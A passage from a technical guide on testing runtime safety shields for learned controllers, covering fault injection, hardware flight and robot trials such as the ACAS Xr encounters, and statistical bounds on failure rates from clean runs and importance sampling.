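- **Wrong noise level.** If the standard error in the vehicle example is really 1.0, the chance of a false bound is about 0.9%, nearly 9,000 times the intended risk.
- **Shared bias.** A sensor that always reads 0.5 m/s² too high will still do so after 25 measurements, because averaging only removes independent errors.
- **Selected measurements.** A shield that kept only the most favourable readings would become overconfident. Feng and colleagues prevent this by choosing which readings to use without looking at their values, and by never reusing a reading in a later cycle. A tester can check whether the code obeys both rules.
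- **Change after learning.** In their train example the unknown values are constant and the bounds only become tighter. If a vehicle learns that its brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² on a dry road and they then deliver 4 in the rain, it hits the wall at 3.5 m/s.

If bounds should be false only once in a million updates, false bounds are too rare to count. The tester can temporarily raise the allowed chance of a false bound to 1%, run 10,000 simulated updates with a known true value, and check that no more than about 100 bounds are false.

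Other shields adapt to new obstacles instead of new physics. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025), a robot explores a place where it can see only nearby obstacles. The designers compute a small shield for each possible obstacle position in advance, and the robot combines the relevant ones as obstacles appear. The combined shields can leave the robot with no allowed action, for example when one permits only a left turn and another only a right turn. The program therefore removes these dead ends and any earlier actions that could force the robot into them.

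Switching from one shield to the next could also be unsafe if the old shield allows a move into a state that the new one can't handle. The design avoids this by treating everything beyond the robot's view as an obstacle. The robots stayed safe in all the experiments, but each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Updating was up to five times faster than computing a new shield, but a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s would still cover 20 metres during a two-second update. A tester should reveal a second obstacle while the shield is still updating for the first, and vary the timing until the robot crashes or has no allowed action left.

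### Certificates checked during operation

Some designers train a neural network as the barrier function h, which separates safe states from unsafe ones. This network, called a neural certificate, proves safety only if it meets the barrier conditions everywhere. Checking this in advance can take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, instead check the conditions during operation, and only for states the system could reach soon. If the certificate fails anywhere in that region, the fallback takes over.

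This is sound only if each check finishes before the next observation and looks ahead by two observation periods plus the time the fallback needs. The braking vehicle observes its state every 0.1 s and needs about 2.3 s to stop from 10 m/s, including the delay, so its checks would have to cover the next 2.5 s.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another. A conventional verification program had found no answer for one certificate after two hours. The runtime check flagged that certificate in 5 of 323 flights with a 4-second forecast and in 164 with a 20-second forecast. A longer forecast covers more states, including many that the satellite would never have reached, so it finds more real defects in the certificate but also causes more needless interventions. The 164 flagged flights were therefore not necessarily all heading for an accident. A tester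 can identify the needless interventions by replaying each flagged flight without the fallback.

The checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the satellite's control period of 100 milliseconds. But the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, and checks take more computation near the edge of the safe region, where the shield has the least time to spare. The tester should therefore steer the system along that edge, load the processor until a check misses its deadline, and confirm that the fallback takes over. The forecast also uses a model of the system, so weak brakes can defeat this shield too. If the model assumes the vehicle can brake at 5 m/s² but it can only brake at 4 m/s², the check may approve a region that the vehicle is about to leave.

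## Repeating the tests on real aircraft and robots

Fault injection covers only the faults a tester thinks of, but real machines have others, often several at once. On a test track, the vehicle's brakes heat up and weaken over a day of repeated stops, its distance readings jitter, its computer sometimes responds late, and its motor may not deliver the commanded acceleration. Hardware runs are slow and expensive, so testers usually repeat only some of the simulated tests. The most useful ones to repeat are those with the smallest safety margins and those whose results depend most on assumed values.

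### Running a dangerous test safely

Testers can place a virtual wall 5 metres in front of a real one by subtracting 5 metres from every distance reading. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, the shield triggers at 12.86 metres as usual, but the vehicle passes through the virtual wall at about 4.7 m/s and stops 2.3 metres short of the real one, so the test exposes the fault without damage. Unlike a wall that exists only in software, this setup also tests the sensor, though on a surface 5 metres farther away than in service.

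Five metres is not enough if the shield never acts. The accelerating vehicle would pass through the virtual wall at about 12.3 m/s, and a safety driver who braked one second later would need 34 metres beyond it to stop. The testers therefore need a second shield that guards the real wall. With the same trigger formula, it would act within half a second of when the first shield should have acted, and it would stay inactive in the run with weak brakes. It needs its own sensor and brake, because a fault in a shared one could disable both shields. Once it acts, the rest of the run no longer tests the first shield.

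Some faults, such as weak brakes, have less effect at low speed, so passing a test there gives little evidence about higher speeds. Comparing measured and predicted stopping distances before each increase in speed is more useful.

Test flights can be planned to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart whether or not the shield works. In *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*, Rorie and Smith describe NASA flights in October 2023 with two helicopters. One carried ACAS Xr, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for helicopters and similar aircraft. Every planned conflict left at least 0.1 nautical miles horizontally and 150 feet vertically between the helicopters, or 0.2 nautical miles horizontally if they were at the same altitude. The crews abandoned a run if they could not see each other at 0.75 nautical miles or were not moving apart at 0.25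 nautical miles.

These rules affected the results. In one head-on encounter, ACAS Xr ordered a descent and then told the pilot to level off while the other helicopter was still descending towards the same altitude. The test conductor stopped the run, so nobody learned whether a later instruction would have resolved the conflict. The pilots obeyed every instruction in these flights, whereas in an earlier simulator study they had disobeyed up to 40% of instructions, mostly because of nearby terrain. The helicopters stayed above 1,500 feet in the flight test, which removed that reason to disobey.

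A safety pilot can handle situations the testers did not foresee, but only with enough time to react. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) therefore designs its alerts to predict a violation early enough for a test pilot to abort the manoeuvre. An early takeover protects the aircraft but leaves the last part of the fallback untested. The tester can run that part in simulation, starting from the state recorded at takeover.

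### The ACAS Xr encounter flights

In August 2025, Reliable Robotics, which develops remotely piloted aircraft, tested ACAS Xr for the US Federal Aviation Administration near Hollister, California. The system ran on a Cessna Caravan that flew landing approaches while a second aircraft, the intruder, followed a route designed to conflict with it. Scripted test cards set the routes and timing. Over eight days, the team flew 56 encounters, of which 21 were overtaking, 17 head-on, 14 crossing and 4 converging.

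The crews followed scripts meant to cause a loss of "well clear" separation, which is much less serious than a near collision. Away from the airport, the limits are 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically, together with a limit on the time to closest approach. Near the airport, the horizontal limit is 1,500 feet. For safety, the scripts required the aircraft to stay at least 2,500 feet apart horizontally, so they could break the 4,000-foot limit but not the 1,500-foot one. Near the airport, the crews instead flew towards a predicted violation and turned away before it happened.

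Reliable Robotics counted 52 of the 56 encounters as successful, meaning the closest approach was within the planned tolerance. The other four fell outside it because of timing. This success rate measures how accurately the crews flew the scripts, not how well ACAS Xr worked.

Four runs used a small drone as the intruder. The drone had to stay below 400 feet, so the team added 3,600 feet to the altitude of every radar track that day to simulate a conflict with the Caravan. Both aircraft reached their positions on time, and the runs counted towards the total, but the radar never detected the drone, so ACAS Xr gave no alert. An offset like this also gives real traffic a false altitude, so the safety pilot needs another way to locate that traffic.

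A survey of the remote pilot gives better evidence about ACAS Xr. The remote pilot controlled the Caravan in 36 encounters and judged that 31 of them needed an alert or guidance. ACAS Xr gave appropriate guidance in 21 of those 31 (68%) and no alert or guidance in 4. The pilot rated the timing as right in 17 cases, somewhat late in 6 and too late in 8. In one encounter, the guidance would have taken the Caravan towards terrain. These are the pilot's judgements, and the pilot knew that each script contained a conflict, but they reveal serious problems that are not apparent from the count of 52 successes.

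The Caravan flights did not test whether following the guidance would have kept the aircraft apart. ACAS Xr had no control over the Caravan, and the remote pilot had been told not to manoeuvre in response to it. Shortly after each closest approach, the safety pilot on board took over and coordinated with the intruder's pilot to separate the aircraft. In NASA's 2023 flights, by contrast, software flew some of ACAS Xr's instructions. In one run, the helicopter kept turning after ACAS Xr had cancelled the turn, a fault that would have been missed if the test had only logged the instructions. The pilot had to notice and report it.

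ACAS Xr also wasn't guarding a learned controller in either set of flights, so the results can't show how a neural network would respond to an override or whether it could safely take back control. The scripted encounters, planned separation and independent position records would work equally well for testing a shield on a learned controller. The pilot survey would too, if someone also measured the outcome.

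The Hollister flights also showed how much a shield depends on its sensors. In earlier hardware-in-the-loop tests, Reliable Robotics had connected the real flight hardware to simulated intruders. These tests exposed delayed alerts and unstable start-up. After the supplier fixed both problems, the alerts were timely and appropriate. In flight, most of the intruder's positions came from transponder replies that gave no direction, and range errors often reached thousands of feet. Reliable Robotics suspects that these poor data caused much of the poor guidance. The flights also revealed that the device did not apply its special rules near the airport. The supplier had not implemented them for this type of data, and the bench tests had used other types.

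### NASA's flights under simultaneous hazards

*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues) describes 115 flights of small drones, mostly with one eight-rotor design. An independent shield monitored a commercial autopilot, which was not a learned controller. In the first 61 flights, between August 2021 and July 2022, the shield only recorded the commands it would have given, so the team could check its decisions before allowing it to intervene. In the next 54, which ended in October 2023, it could change the autopilot's mode.

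The drone flew over an empty test range to which the team had added virtual buildings and crowds. The shield was supposed to make the drone hover if it came within 50 feet of a building. If the risk to people below was serious, the shield was supposed to send the drone to an assigned landing point or, in the worst cases, land it immediately. The team also entered a constant strong wind in the software, which raised the estimated chance of losing control enough for a crowd alone to trigger a landing.

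Sometimes the drone met two hazards at once. In one flight, it came close to a building while approaching a dense crowd, and the shield chose to send it to the assigned landing point rather than have it hover. Later in that flight, the drone was between two buildings and above a crowd, and the shield chose to land it immediately. Both choices followed the specified priorities, which can be tested only when hazards occur together.

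A relay allowed the pilot to cut the shield's connection to the autopilot. After each intervention, the pilot opened the relay, flew past the hazard and reconnected the shield for the next test. This let the team test several hazards in one flight, but it affected when the shield could intervene. In the immediate-landing test, both alerts were already active when the pilot closed the relay, and the drone then began to descend. The run therefore tested which fallback the shield chose, but not whether it would have acted early enough. Landing in a crowd could itself injure people, and because the pilot took over again within seconds, the run also did not test whether the landing would end safely.

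In another flight, the drone had a real fault as it approached a virtual building. Its radio link to the ground weakened, and the autopilot's own safety function sent it towards a landing point before the shield reacted to the building. Testers therefore need to record which safety mechanism acted, or they may credit the shield with another system's response.

Ancel and colleagues conclude that the virtual hazards gave good evidence that the functions worked as designed but did not fully validate them for real conditions. The shield had exact positions for its virtual buildings, but a real city could contain a crane missing from the map.

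### Neural-network controllers on laboratory drones

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, tested a shield on learned controllers. In an Air Force Research Laboratory facility, they used drones to imitate one spacecraft inspecting another. Neural networks trained in simulation chose the thrust, and a filtering shield enforced limits on speed and distance, including a minimum distance of 10 metres from the target. The team ran six experiments, four of them with the shield. In one, a scripted controller steered straight at the target.

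At first, the controller and shield used only the simulated spacecraft's position, and the drone copied its path. In the scripted collision test, the shield stopped the simulated spacecraft at the 10-metre limit, but the drone drifted past it. The shield could not correct this because it had no data on the drone. The team then repeated three experiments with the drone's measured position as input. In the collision test, both the simulated and measured positions crossed the limit, but the shield kept the spacecraft near the limit and prevented a collision.

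Dunlap and colleagues call the controller and shield robust to real disturbances. That is fair if the aim was to avoid a collision, but the shield failed to maintain its minimum distance. The size of the breach means little for a real spacecraft because the experiment scaled distances down by a factor of 65. The 10-metre limit became about 15 centimetres, so a drone error of 1.5 centimetres counted as about a metre. A shield on a real spacecraft would still need a margin that covers measurement error.

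The laboratory had a second shield, based on the drone's own dynamics, to keep it away from the walls. When one network received real measurements, its thrust commands fluctuated rapidly and the drone drifted from the expected path towards a wall. The second shield intervened, and the drone temporarily stopped following the network's path. Much the same happened when the team repeated the run with the spacecraft shield on. Dunlap and colleagues suggest shrinking the path further so that it stays clear of the walls. That would avoid the interruption but make every position error larger relative to the path.

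### Shields on human drivers and pilots

Some later hardware trials used people as the controller. Singletary and colleagues report that their shield on the modified F-16 passed all 14 test points in September 2024, including the pilots' deliberate attempts to break its limits. A skilled pilot can adapt an attack during a flight, which a fixed script can't do. But a pilot knows where the limits are and is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a neural network.

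*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a trial in which a driver tried to race a real car around an oval track. A learned shield changed the driver's steering by up to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees) and kept the car on the track. When the researchers replayed the driver's original commands for one turn in a simulator, the simulated car left the track.

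Replaying the driver's commands in a simulator without the shield is a practical way to estimate whether an intervention on hardware was needed. However, the driver gave those commands while feeling the shield's corrections. Without the shield, the driver might have noticed the car running wide and steered harder. A learned controller allows a better replay because the tester can run it in the simulator, where it can react to the new path.

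Testers must also keep the shield's settings fixed or record them. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) trains a racing controller on the car itself. Its heading limit loosens after each successful lap and tightens after the car leaves the track, so two laps may test the shield with different trigger settings.

### Replaying the humanoid failures on a Unitree G1

Bao and colleagues tested whether the failures their search had found in simulation also occurred on a real humanoid robot, a Unitree G1. They randomly chose one failure scenario for each of the seven filters, replayed it in simulation, and then gave the real robot the same sequence of goals with an obstacle in the same place. All seven filters failed in the same general way as in simulation. In the example they describe in detail, the robot's arm completed its original task without touching the obstacle, but hit it when an extra goal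 came first. The obstacle alone therefore did not make the task impossible.

The team used only the robot's upper body and one stationary obstacle. The benchmark's developers had properly tested its transfer to real robots only for the upper body, and reproducing the exact speeds of several moving obstacles would have been hard. A collision or sudden stop could also have damaged a $50,000 robot. The replay is good evidence that these failures were not simulator errors. But it covered only one scenario per filter, so it can't show how often simulated failures carry over to real robots or which filter is safest. It also included no scenarios in which the simulator predicted success, so it could not reveal failures that the simulator misses.

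### Comparing simulated and real runs

A fair comparison between simulation and flight needs the same conditions and inputs in both. Barrows, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Evaluation of In-Flight Strategic Path Planning Automation for Future High-Density Operations*, re-simulated 17 runs from a NASA helicopter test. The software planned routes around other traffic and was not a shield, but the method applies to shields. The team loaded the wind data from each flight and repeated the pilot's choices at the recorded times. They then scored how closely the simulation matched the flight on when a conflict appeared, how many times the software calculated solutions, which kinds it offered and when it offered them.

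For the two timing measures, the score was

1 − |flight time − simulated time| / length of one planning cycle.

With a 20-second cycle, a difference of 2 seconds scores 90%. The average over all four measures was 89.6%, but it covers only 14 of the 17 runs. The team left out two runs that lacked the events needed for scoring and one whose planning cycles were obviously different. A shield tester should keep a run like that last one in the results, because testers may learn the most about the simulator from a large disagreement. An average can also hide a dangerous error, such as a shield triggering half a second late, which could cause a crash even if everything else matched the simulation.

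The simulations also showed how much a mistake in the flight test had mattered. The planning software had received incorrect wind predictions, which the team discovered only after the flights. To reproduce the flights, the team repeated the error in the simulations. When it reran some of them with the correct predictions, several odd results disappeared. Rerunning a simulation with only one input changed is a good way to confirm a suspected cause.

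Calculation time also depended on computing power. A set of solutions took 5.4 seconds on average in flight and 6.7 seconds in the main simulation, but 31.9 seconds on a simulated computer with fewer processor cores and less memory. Even on the same computer, the conflict was detected earlier in the last two of five repeats of one run than in the first three. Testers should therefore repeat both the real and the simulated run several times. A difference between them points to a modelling error only if it exceeds the normal variation between repeats.

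When the difference is real, the final distance alone rarely identifies the cause. In the test matrix, the accelerating vehicle that starts 12.76 metres from the wall at 10 m/s should stop 1.35 metres short of it. Suppose the real vehicle repeatedly stops only half a metre short. The brakes might respond 0.06 seconds late, or they might deliver 4.62 m/s² instead of 5. A run at 5 m/s can separate the two explanations:

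| Explanation | Gap left after starting at 10 m/s, 12.76 m away | Gap left after starting at 5 m/s, 3.86 m away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator is correct | 1.35 m | 0.65 m |
| Brakes respond 0.06 s late | 0.5 m | 0.2 m |
| Brakes deliver 4.62 m/s² | 0.5 m | 0.4 m |

A recording of the actual deceleration would settle the question. The tester should compare the simulated and real recordings in the order of events, from the sensor reading to the trigger, the command, the brakes and the vehicle's motion. The first signal that differs shows where to look for the fault. Adjusting several simulator settings until the final distances match could hide the fault and give wrong predictions at other speeds.

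Although the vehicle stopped in time, either explanation means that an assumption behind its trigger is wrong. With either fault, the corrected simulator predicts a crash in the matrix case that starts at 12.96 metres, just outside the trigger distance. The engineers should correct the fault or change the trigger, rerun the whole matrix in simulation, and then predict the result of a new hardware run before carrying it out. If they can't explain the difference, they should plan further hardware tests around the worse result and keep the speed down until they can.

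## How much confidence the test results support

After a team fixes the faults it found in simulation and on the track, it has to decide what its results support. It may want to claim that the shield can fail, that the shield's failure rate is below some limit, or that the shield never fails.

A single failed run shows that a shield can fail, provided the system was still recoverable when the shield could first have acted. It doesn't matter how the tester found the scenario, so scripted tests and automated searches both work well. To claim that failures are rarer than some rate, the tester needs to draw scenarios at random in the proportions in which they occur in use, or correct for drawing them differently. To claim that no failure exists, someone must prove it or test every case. Testing every case is feasible for small parts of a shield, such as logic that chooses one of three commands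 from a few yes-or-no inputs, but not for parts whose inputs are continuous speeds and distances.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that software engineers have long made a similar distinction. Debug testing looks for faults to fix, while acceptance testing measures reliability and usually draws its cases from the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario testing of self-driving cars mostly resembles debug testing and cannot yet show how much risk remains.

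### What a series of clean runs proves

If a shield fails in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, a tester who has seen n clean runs rules out every p that would have made such a series less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so with 95% confidence

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

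After 52 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 5.6%, so the shield could still fail about once in 18 runs. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes 2,995 runs without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, rounded up). The formula doesn't apply to the 52 successful encounters flown at Hollister, because those flights were used to measure how accurately the crews flew their scripts.

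If one of the runs fails, the tester needs the Clopper–Pearson interval, which extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned controllers, uses it because common approximations are badly wrong when the failure rate is near zero. The simplest approximation gives a margin of error of zero whenever no runs fail, even if there were only a few runs. Bounding the failure rate at one in a thousand takes 4,742 runs with one failure, compared with 2,995 with none.

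The tester must choose the number of runs beforehand. Suppose a team plans 2,995 runs, sees one failure and decides to extend the test to 4,742 runs. A shield with a true failure rate of one in a thousand runs now has two chances to pass, and the risk of wrongly accepting it rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Teams that want the option to stop early or continue need a sequential test, which accounts for checking the results more than once.

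### Which runs count

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of failure as a run in actual use. Scripted tests violate both assumptions. In a simulator with fixed delays, 2,995 runs of the case that starts 12.96 metres from the wall would give a tester no more information than one run. The twelve cases in the braking vehicle's test matrix were also chosen because they are difficult, not because they are common. Passing them does not guarantee that the shield will do even better in ordinary use, because every case has a stationary wall and none tests how the shield responds to a reversing lorry.

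Hardware runs can be less independent than they look. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that robot trials may share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. Suppose a team drives 100 approaches a day for 30 days without a failure, and the shield fails only on wet roads. Each day the road is either wet or dry throughout, so the team has sampled only 30 days of road conditions, and the share of days on which the shield would fail could be as high as 9.5%. Treating the 3,000 runs as independent would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate.

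The bound also depends on how accurately the test oracle detects failures. If it detects only half of them, 2,995 runs with no reported failures give a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Simulated runs bound the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate on the road. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the two rates directly, but caution that a small real sample will usually contain no failures when failures are rare. If 500 real runs and 500 simulated runs all pass, the observed rates match, but the real rate could still be 0.6%.

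Because most trips never need the shield, testing the claim in two parts takes far fewer runs. If the learned controller needs the shield on at most one trip in 1,000, and the shield fails in at most one in 1,000 of those situations, together they will cause a crash on at most one trip in a million. Showing this directly would take about 3 million clean trips, while the two-part test takes 2,995 clean runs in which the shield has to act, plus a few thousand trips to measure how often it is needed. If each part has 95% confidence, the combined claim has at least 90%. This holds only if the 2,995 runs are drawn from the situations that this controller actually gets into, for example by starting simulations from logged states in which the trigger condition held.

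### Why a search's success rate is not a failure rate

An adversarial search looks for scenarios in which the system is likely to fail, so the share of failures depends on how good the search is. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) of NASA trained a learner to choose pilots' manoeuvres in encounters under ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones. In 97% of runs, the aircraft came within 50 feet of each other horizontally and 15 feet vertically. A better learner would raise that figure even if ACAS sXu stayed the same.

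The probability of the particular failure that a search finds can understate the failure rate in use. In adaptive stress testing, this probability becomes tiny when a run contains many random events, and Lipkis and Agogino warn that people may misread it as a sign of exceptionally low risk. The failure rate in use is the sum of the probabilities of all failing sequences, including those that differ only slightly. A thousand failing sequences, each with a probability of one in a million, add up to a failure rate of one in a thousand.

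### How importance sampling corrects the choice of scenarios

Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on dangerous scenarios and still estimate the failure rate in use. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in use and q(x) its probability in the test. Each failure then counts as w(x) = p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and the estimate from n runs is

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ),

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the tester draws a scenario fifty times too often, each failure in it counts as one fiftieth. The average result is Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x), which is the failure rate in use.

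In the example of the frozen distance sensor, the dangerous stretch from 12.86 to 16 metres makes up 0.314% of the 1,000-metre approach, so that is the true failure rate. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 scenarios, drawing half from the whole approach and half from the stretch between 10 and 20 metres.

- In use, each metre of the approach has a probability of 0.001.
- In the test, each metre between 10 and 20 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0505.
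- A failure there has a weight of 0.001/0.0505 = 0.0198.
- The tester should see about 159 failures, which give an estimate of 159 × 0.0198/1,000 = 0.315%.

The uncorrected share of 15.9% would be about fifty times too high. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points, and plain random sampling would need around 60,000 runs to match that precision.

### When the tester never samples a failure region

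Now suppose the vehicle switches maps 500 metres from the wall, and a software fault disables the shield if the sensor freezes within a 5-metre stretch there. The true failure rate is 0.814%. A tester who draws all 1,000 scenarios from between 10 and 20 metres will see about 314 failures, each with a weight of 0.01, and will report 0.314% with a 95% interval of roughly 0.29% to 0.34%. The tester cannot detect the error from these results, and weighting cannot correct it, because no scenario was drawn from the stretch where the fault occurs. More runs from the same range would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

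Tests can badly underestimate the failure rate even when every scenario has some chance of selection. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a disturbance that follows a bell curve and causes failures at both extremes, while the tester's samples centre on only one of them. If the failures begin three standard deviations from the mean on either side, the true rate is 0.27%. Samples centred on the upper limit reach the lower one about once in a billion draws, so the tester will almost certainly report half the true rate. The paper proves that such an estimate can look precise while being far too low. The cross-entropy method carries the same risk.

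A defensive mixture reduces the danger by always drawing some scenarios from the operational profile. In the example with the map fault, the half of the scenarios drawn from the whole approach should include an average of 2.5 failures from the faulty stretch, each with a weight of 2, but there is still an 8% chance that it includes none.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that allows for this possibility. If a fraction α of the scenarios comes from the targeted region, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the failure rate is then at most

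Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)),

where Z is the weighted estimate and V the sample variance of the weighted results. For the original frozen-sensor test, with 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, this comes to about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the last term. Plain random sampling would typically find three failures in 1,000 runs, which give a bound of about 0.8%. Importance sampling therefore gives a much better estimate here but a worse guarantee, unless the tester runs many more scenarios.

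Dietrich and colleagues used their method to check a calculated recoverable set for a car following another. The calculation assumed braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car could brake at only 3 m/s². About 0.845% of the starting states in the set led to a collision, most of them near its edge, and the importance-sampling bound approached that figure faster than the ordinary bound. For a simulated drone the advantage was small, with bounds of 1.38% and 1.43% after a million runs. The 0.845% is not a crash rate in traffic, because they sampled the set uniformly and real cars start from some of its states more often than others.

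### NASA's sampling with an adversarial learner

Lipkis and Agogino used what their learner had learned about failures to estimate the failure rate. They tested this on a simulated aircraft that drifts in gusts as it approaches a runway and fails if it lands too far to either side. The aircraft never corrects its course, so a formula gives the true probability of failure, 4.023 × 10⁻¹³. Plain sampling would need more than a trillion runs, on average, to produce one failure.

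The learner trained for 25,000 runs to find the likeliest gusts that lead to a failure from any position. The team then sampled 10 million runs from gusts centred on the learner's choices, mixed with 5% ordinary gusts, and weighted the failures. The estimated failure probability was 3.253 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.378 × 10⁻¹³. This was 19% too low, which is close for so rare an event. However, Lipkis and Agogino found that partly trained learners consistently gave low estimates, which would make a shield look safer than it is. Testers could not measure this error on a real shield, because they would have no formula for the true probability.

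Long runs make the weights unstable, because a run's weight is the product of the weights at every step. If each of 33 steps contributes a factor between 0.8 and 1.25, the product can be anywhere from 0.0006 to about 1,600, and a handful of runs can dominate the estimate. *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) therefore replaces the weighting with a method that starts from a failure the learner found and repeatedly makes small random changes to it, which produces failures in their natural proportions. To estimate the failure rate, the method moves in stages from ordinary runs towards failing ones and adds up the changes in the logarithm of the probability. For a drone losing height in turbulence, it gave an estimate of 8.6 × 10⁻¹², with a standard error of a factor of about 1.8, against a true value of 9.9 × 10⁻¹².

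Another test used a hovering drone whose controller contained a sign error. In narrow diagonal corridors, the controller made no correction. Ten million plain random runs produced no failures, while the learner found the way out along the corridors after about 10,000 training runs. By the formula for clean runs, the 10 million would have supported a failure rate below one in 3 million. That claim may well have been true, but it did not mean that the controller had no bug.

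### What coverage adds

Coverage is the share of situations on a given list that the tests have exercised. It can reveal gaps that a failure rate doesn't show, because a thousand random runs may never trigger a rarely used part of the shield.

The tester can divide states into cells by speed and distance, with smaller cells near the trigger and the recovery limit. A cell should count as covered only if the controller issued a dangerous command there. Each trigger condition needs a test in which only that condition should fire. The Collins taxiing shield can halt the aircraft if either its current or its predicted distance from the centreline is too large, so a test in which both are too large would pass even if the code ignored one. Exclusions and hand-back rules also need tests on both sides of their limits.

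Each fallback branch also needs its own runs. Auto ACAS can choose among nine escape manoeuvres, and a thousand successful runs of one provide little evidence about the other eight. The branches that handle a late solver or an unrecoverable state are easy to forget because they almost never run. Six possible faults, each present or absent, give 15 pairs and 64 combinations. Testing the pairs is worthwhile even when each fault is harmless alone, as with the slightly weak brakes and slightly late response that caused a crash only when combined.

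Coverage figures depend on how the tester lists the scenarios. Suppose a tester divides the 1,000-metre approach into 10-metre cells and freezes the sensor once in the middle of each. The test at 15 metres ends in a crash. With 20-metre cells, the nearest tests are at 10 and 30 metres, and no run ends in a crash, although this suite has 100% coverage just as the first one does.

The results for each category can support an overall failure rate if the tester also knows how often each category occurs. Zhao and colleagues write the overall rate as Σ θᵢ · Opᵢ, where θᵢ is the failure rate in category i and Opᵢ is its share of operation. If 90% of approaches are on dry roads, 9% on wet roads and 1% on icy roads, and the shield fails in 0.1%, 1% and 10% of them respectively, the overall rate is 0.28%, and icy roads account for more than a third of it.

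The number of faults found and fixed is a poor measure of safety because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the bugs would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing many such bugs may help less than removing one that causes a failure every five years.

### What to rerun after a change

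A result applies to the version and conditions that the team tested. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes between changes to the system, to its use and to the way testers judge it. For shields too, each kind of change can invalidate a different part of the evidence.

| Change | Evidence that can remain valid | What to rerun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned controller | Proofs and scripted tests that cover every command the new controller can issue | Shared-sensor faults, hand-back, needless interventions and all failure rates in use |
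| Trigger or fallback | Measurements of the brakes, sensors and unchanged delays | The whole matrix, all saved failures and new searches |
| Computer or sensor | Proofs whose assumptions still hold | Timing, sensor faults and cases near the trigger |
| Operating conditions | Checks of the code within the old range | Measurements of the assumptions, failure rates and scenarios for the new conditions |
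| Test oracle | The recordings | The verdicts, and any run whose recording lacks the necessary data |

If only the controller changes, the shield's main evidence remains valid provided that it never depended on the old controller behaving well. The new controller must also stay within the command limits that the proof and scripts assumed, and it must not affect the shield's sensors or timing. These conditions are easy to break by accident. Suppose the braking vehicle's acceleration limit of 2 m/s² was set by the old controller's software, not by the engine, and the new controller commands 3 m/s². The correct trigger distance at 10 m/s rises from 12.86 to 13.30 metres, but the shield still triggers at 12.86 metres, so the vehicle hits the wall at about 2 m/s. A larger neural network could also take processor time from the shield.

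Even when these conditions hold, failure rates in use don't carry over to a new controller, which may need the shield more often or in situations where the fallback has less room. The shield can still be correct in every state it was designed for, but the earlier count of clean trips no longer describes the whole system.

The count of clean runs restarts from zero after any change to the shield, even one that fixes a failure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires tests that support a reliability claim to use the same software version. But discarding all earlier evidence can be wasteful, particularly when only the operating conditions have changed.

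*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence is worth when operating conditions change. In its example, a self-driving car has completed 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure and then starts driving in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The 1,000 winter scenarios are then worth about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would add less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the comparison is valid. The calculation also doesn't support using summer evidence for winter driving.

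### Combining tests, proofs and operating records

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. For the braking vehicle, a proof can show that the trigger works at every speed if the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and respond within 0.2 seconds. Tests can then check that the code implements the trigger and that the real brakes meet those figures. Operating records can show how often the controller needs the shield, and whether the brakes remain good enough as they wear. Zheng and colleagues describe how a failed test can expose a wrong assumption in a proof, and how testers can use the constraints in a proof to decide where to look.

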